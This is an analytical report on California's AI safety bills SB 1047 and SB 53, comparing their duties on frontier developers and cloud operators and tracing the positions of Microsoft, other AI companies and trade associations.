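Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing how the developer would test the model for dangers. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

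Wiener and the committees rewrote the bill several times. Early versions let developers avoid most of the duties if they could rule out hazardous capabilities before training began. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model before training it. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing, but it made the bill stricter by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to assess the risks.

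In August, Wiener amended SB 1047 to drop a planned state oversight division and stop the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

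### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Trade associations had made similar arguments all year. The similarity doesn't show that they persuaded him, and SB 53, which he signed, still defines frontier models by computing power.

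After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Senator Wiener built SB 53 around their recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. His office said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
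| Main duty | Test models and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers and be able to shut down their computing | No duties |
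| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Highest penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation, 10 times the maximum in SB 53.

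In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to require yearly independent audits starting in 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Wiener's amendments of September 5 removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In a September 11 analysis, the committee's staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

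### How the bills would have reached Microsoft

Microsoft would have had duties under either bill once it trained a large enough model. Under SB 53, the heavier set of duties would apply because Microsoft's revenue is far above the bill's threshold. It is unclear whether Microsoft had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by September 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it named Microsoft among the frontier developers that already had safety policies similar to Anthropic's. If that is right, the bill would have required Microsoft to continue what it had already started.

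SB 1047 would have made a bigger difference to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster could train a covered model in about 12 days. Whenever a customer bought enough computing power to do that, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was and what it wanted the computing for
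- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- keep the records for seven years and hand them to the state on request
- be able to shut down the machines the customer was training on

Penalties for cluster operators would have started at $50,000, a small sum for a company of Microsoft's size. The June version also required operators to publish a uniform price schedule and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. These rules could have complicated any special terms that Microsoft gave OpenAI, though neither company is on record as objecting to them.

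Both bills also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. In SB 1047, it was meant partly as an alternative to the few large companies that sell cloud computing, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). SB 53 dropped all of SB 1047's duties on private cloud providers, which were the part of that bill most specific to companies like Microsoft.

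Microsoft's role as OpenAI's partner is harder to classify. SB 1047 would have treated OpenAI as the developer of a model it trained on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft as the cluster operator. Under the June version, Microsoft would also have become a developer if it gave the model at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training. Below that level, OpenAI would have remained responsible for the altered model.

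Assembly staff doubted that this division made sense. They estimated that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), using leaked figures that they warned might be unreliable. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior starts to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Microsoft could therefore have changed an OpenAI model substantially without taking over legal responsibility for it.

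Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval. He told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Prompt reporting is the more plausible outcome, because the bill protected employees who raised concerns, while its safety duties covered only models far larger than any that existed in 2022.

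### What Microsoft said

Shortly before the Assembly's final vote on SB 1047, Microsoft told KQED that it had not taken a position on the bill. Robyn Hines, its senior director of state government affairs, wrote that Microsoft would prefer federal legislation but would continue to work with Wiener and others. Lovely (2024) reported on August 15, in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that a Microsoft lobbyist had described the company as officially neutral.

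An article in The Markup complicates this account. Published three days before Lovely's, it reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had all sent lawmakers lengthy letters about SB 1047, and it grouped them with the technology giants that opposed the bill. It quoted criticism from Meta and Google but nothing from Microsoft. No copy of Microsoft's letter was found, though it would be the best evidence of what the company wanted changed. The letter may be consistent with what Microsoft told KQED, since a company can raise objections at length without formally opposing a bill.

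Open-source advocates criticized the bill at a town hall with Wiener at GitHub, a software-sharing platform that Microsoft owns. Hosting the event is not evidence that Microsoft agreed with them.

Microsoft made both of its statements in August. It reported lobbying on SB 1047 that quarter, but nothing shows whether it asked Newsom to sign or veto the bill in September.

Letters, committee analyses and press reports gave no Microsoft position on SB 53, and the September 11 analysis doesn't list the company among the bill's supporters or opponents. Microsoft said it was neutral on SB 1047, but that doesn't establish that it was neutral on SB 53, because SB 1047 was a different bill with much heavier requirements.

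### What the associations argued

Ten associations wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 8, 2024, to oppose SB 1047. They included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software and Information Industry Association, which published the letter (SIIA, 2024). They objected mainly that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky uses. They also wanted California to wait for federal standards and argued that developers should not be liable for harm done by other people who had modified a model.

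In the part of the letter about cloud computing, the associations said it was unclear who "operates" a cluster: the owner of the machines, the owner of the software running them, or the customer renting them. They also objected to having to predict what customers would do with the computing they bought.

These objections continued after the bill was amended. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated August 23, warned that the customer checks would drive business away from American cloud providers, and compared the bill to making an engine's designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around it. In its September veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the checks "industry-killing".

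Assembly staff had answered some of this in June. They wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. They also pointed out that a developer would need to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that it controlled, so the requirement would not affect open-source users. The engine comparison also does not fit the wording of the bill, which required reasonable precautions rather than certainty.

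BSA sent its own letters to the Legislature in April and June instead of signing the coalition's letter. In June, the committee recorded BSA's position as "oppose unless amended" and listed the chamber and TechNet as outright opponents.

In 2025 the roles reversed. BSA (2025) opposed SB 53 outright in an August 21 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It said that published safety protocols might give criminals a roadmap, that there were too few qualified auditors, and that the definition of a safety incident was too broad. Under that definition, a company would have had to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), even if the employee changed nothing.

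The September 5 amendments dealt with the last two objections by removing the audits and limiting reports of unauthorized access to cases that caused death or injury. The committee still listed BSA as an opponent on September 11, under a slightly different name, but staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had moved to "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. In a joint letter, they thanked Wiener for his changes but asked for at least 60 days to fix violations before facing penalties. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model too. The chamber had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt startups, and now complained that SB 53 left out most small developers. In both years, however, the associations had argued that size is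 a poor guide to risk.

### How the six companies compared

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 early and openly. In a June letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would discourage the release of open-source models. OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill on August 21 (OpenAI, 2024).

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic had helped shape the amendments. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. He was speaking for himself, and there is no record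 of a position from xAI.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No position: statement to KQED, August | Not on the committee's list of September 11 |
| OpenAI | Opposed: letter to Wiener, August 21 | Not on the list |
| Google | Opposed: letter to lawmakers, quoted by The Markup on August 12 | Not on the list |
| Meta | Opposed: letter to Wiener, June | Not on the list |
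| Anthropic | Support if amended: letter to Wiener, July. Cautious support: letter to Newsom, August 21 | Supported: public endorsement and letter to the Legislature, September |
| xAI | None found; Musk's personal support, August 26 | Not on the list |

A company missing from the committee's list may still have commented elsewhere. Anthropic was the only one of the six to register support for SB 53. It argued that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs.

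### Whether an association speaks for its members

Microsoft can be shown to have belonged to only one of these associations at the time, BSA. News reports named Microsoft as a member in 2024, and BSA's letter on SB 53 lists it among 40 members. No membership lists from the period were found for the chamber, TechNet or the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Lovely named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta as TechNet members, but not Microsoft, though his list may not have been complete.

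BSA's letters may reflect Microsoft's views. Reporters found that Google worked through such groups against a California privacy bill that it did not officially oppose, so a company may oppose a bill without saying so publicly. Few of BSA's 40 members were likely to train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover, and the association would have had little reason to fight the bill against the wishes of those few. Microsoft was one of them, but so was OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in its own name, so BSA's stance could have come from OpenAI.

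The evidence against the inference is more direct. Microsoft supported AB 3211 after BSA had objected to an earlier version. In mid-August 2024, TechNet was opposing SB 1047 with Anthropic among its members, and within a week Anthropic had offered Newsom its cautious support for the bill. In both cases the company's support followed amendments. BSA's letter of August 21, 2025, is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft thought of the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed, which Wiener had amended two weeks after BSA wrote.

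Microsoft's stated preference for federal law doesn't show whether it supported or opposed the bills either. BSA and OpenAI expressed the same preference while opposing these bills, and Anthropic expressed it in its letter supporting SB 53.
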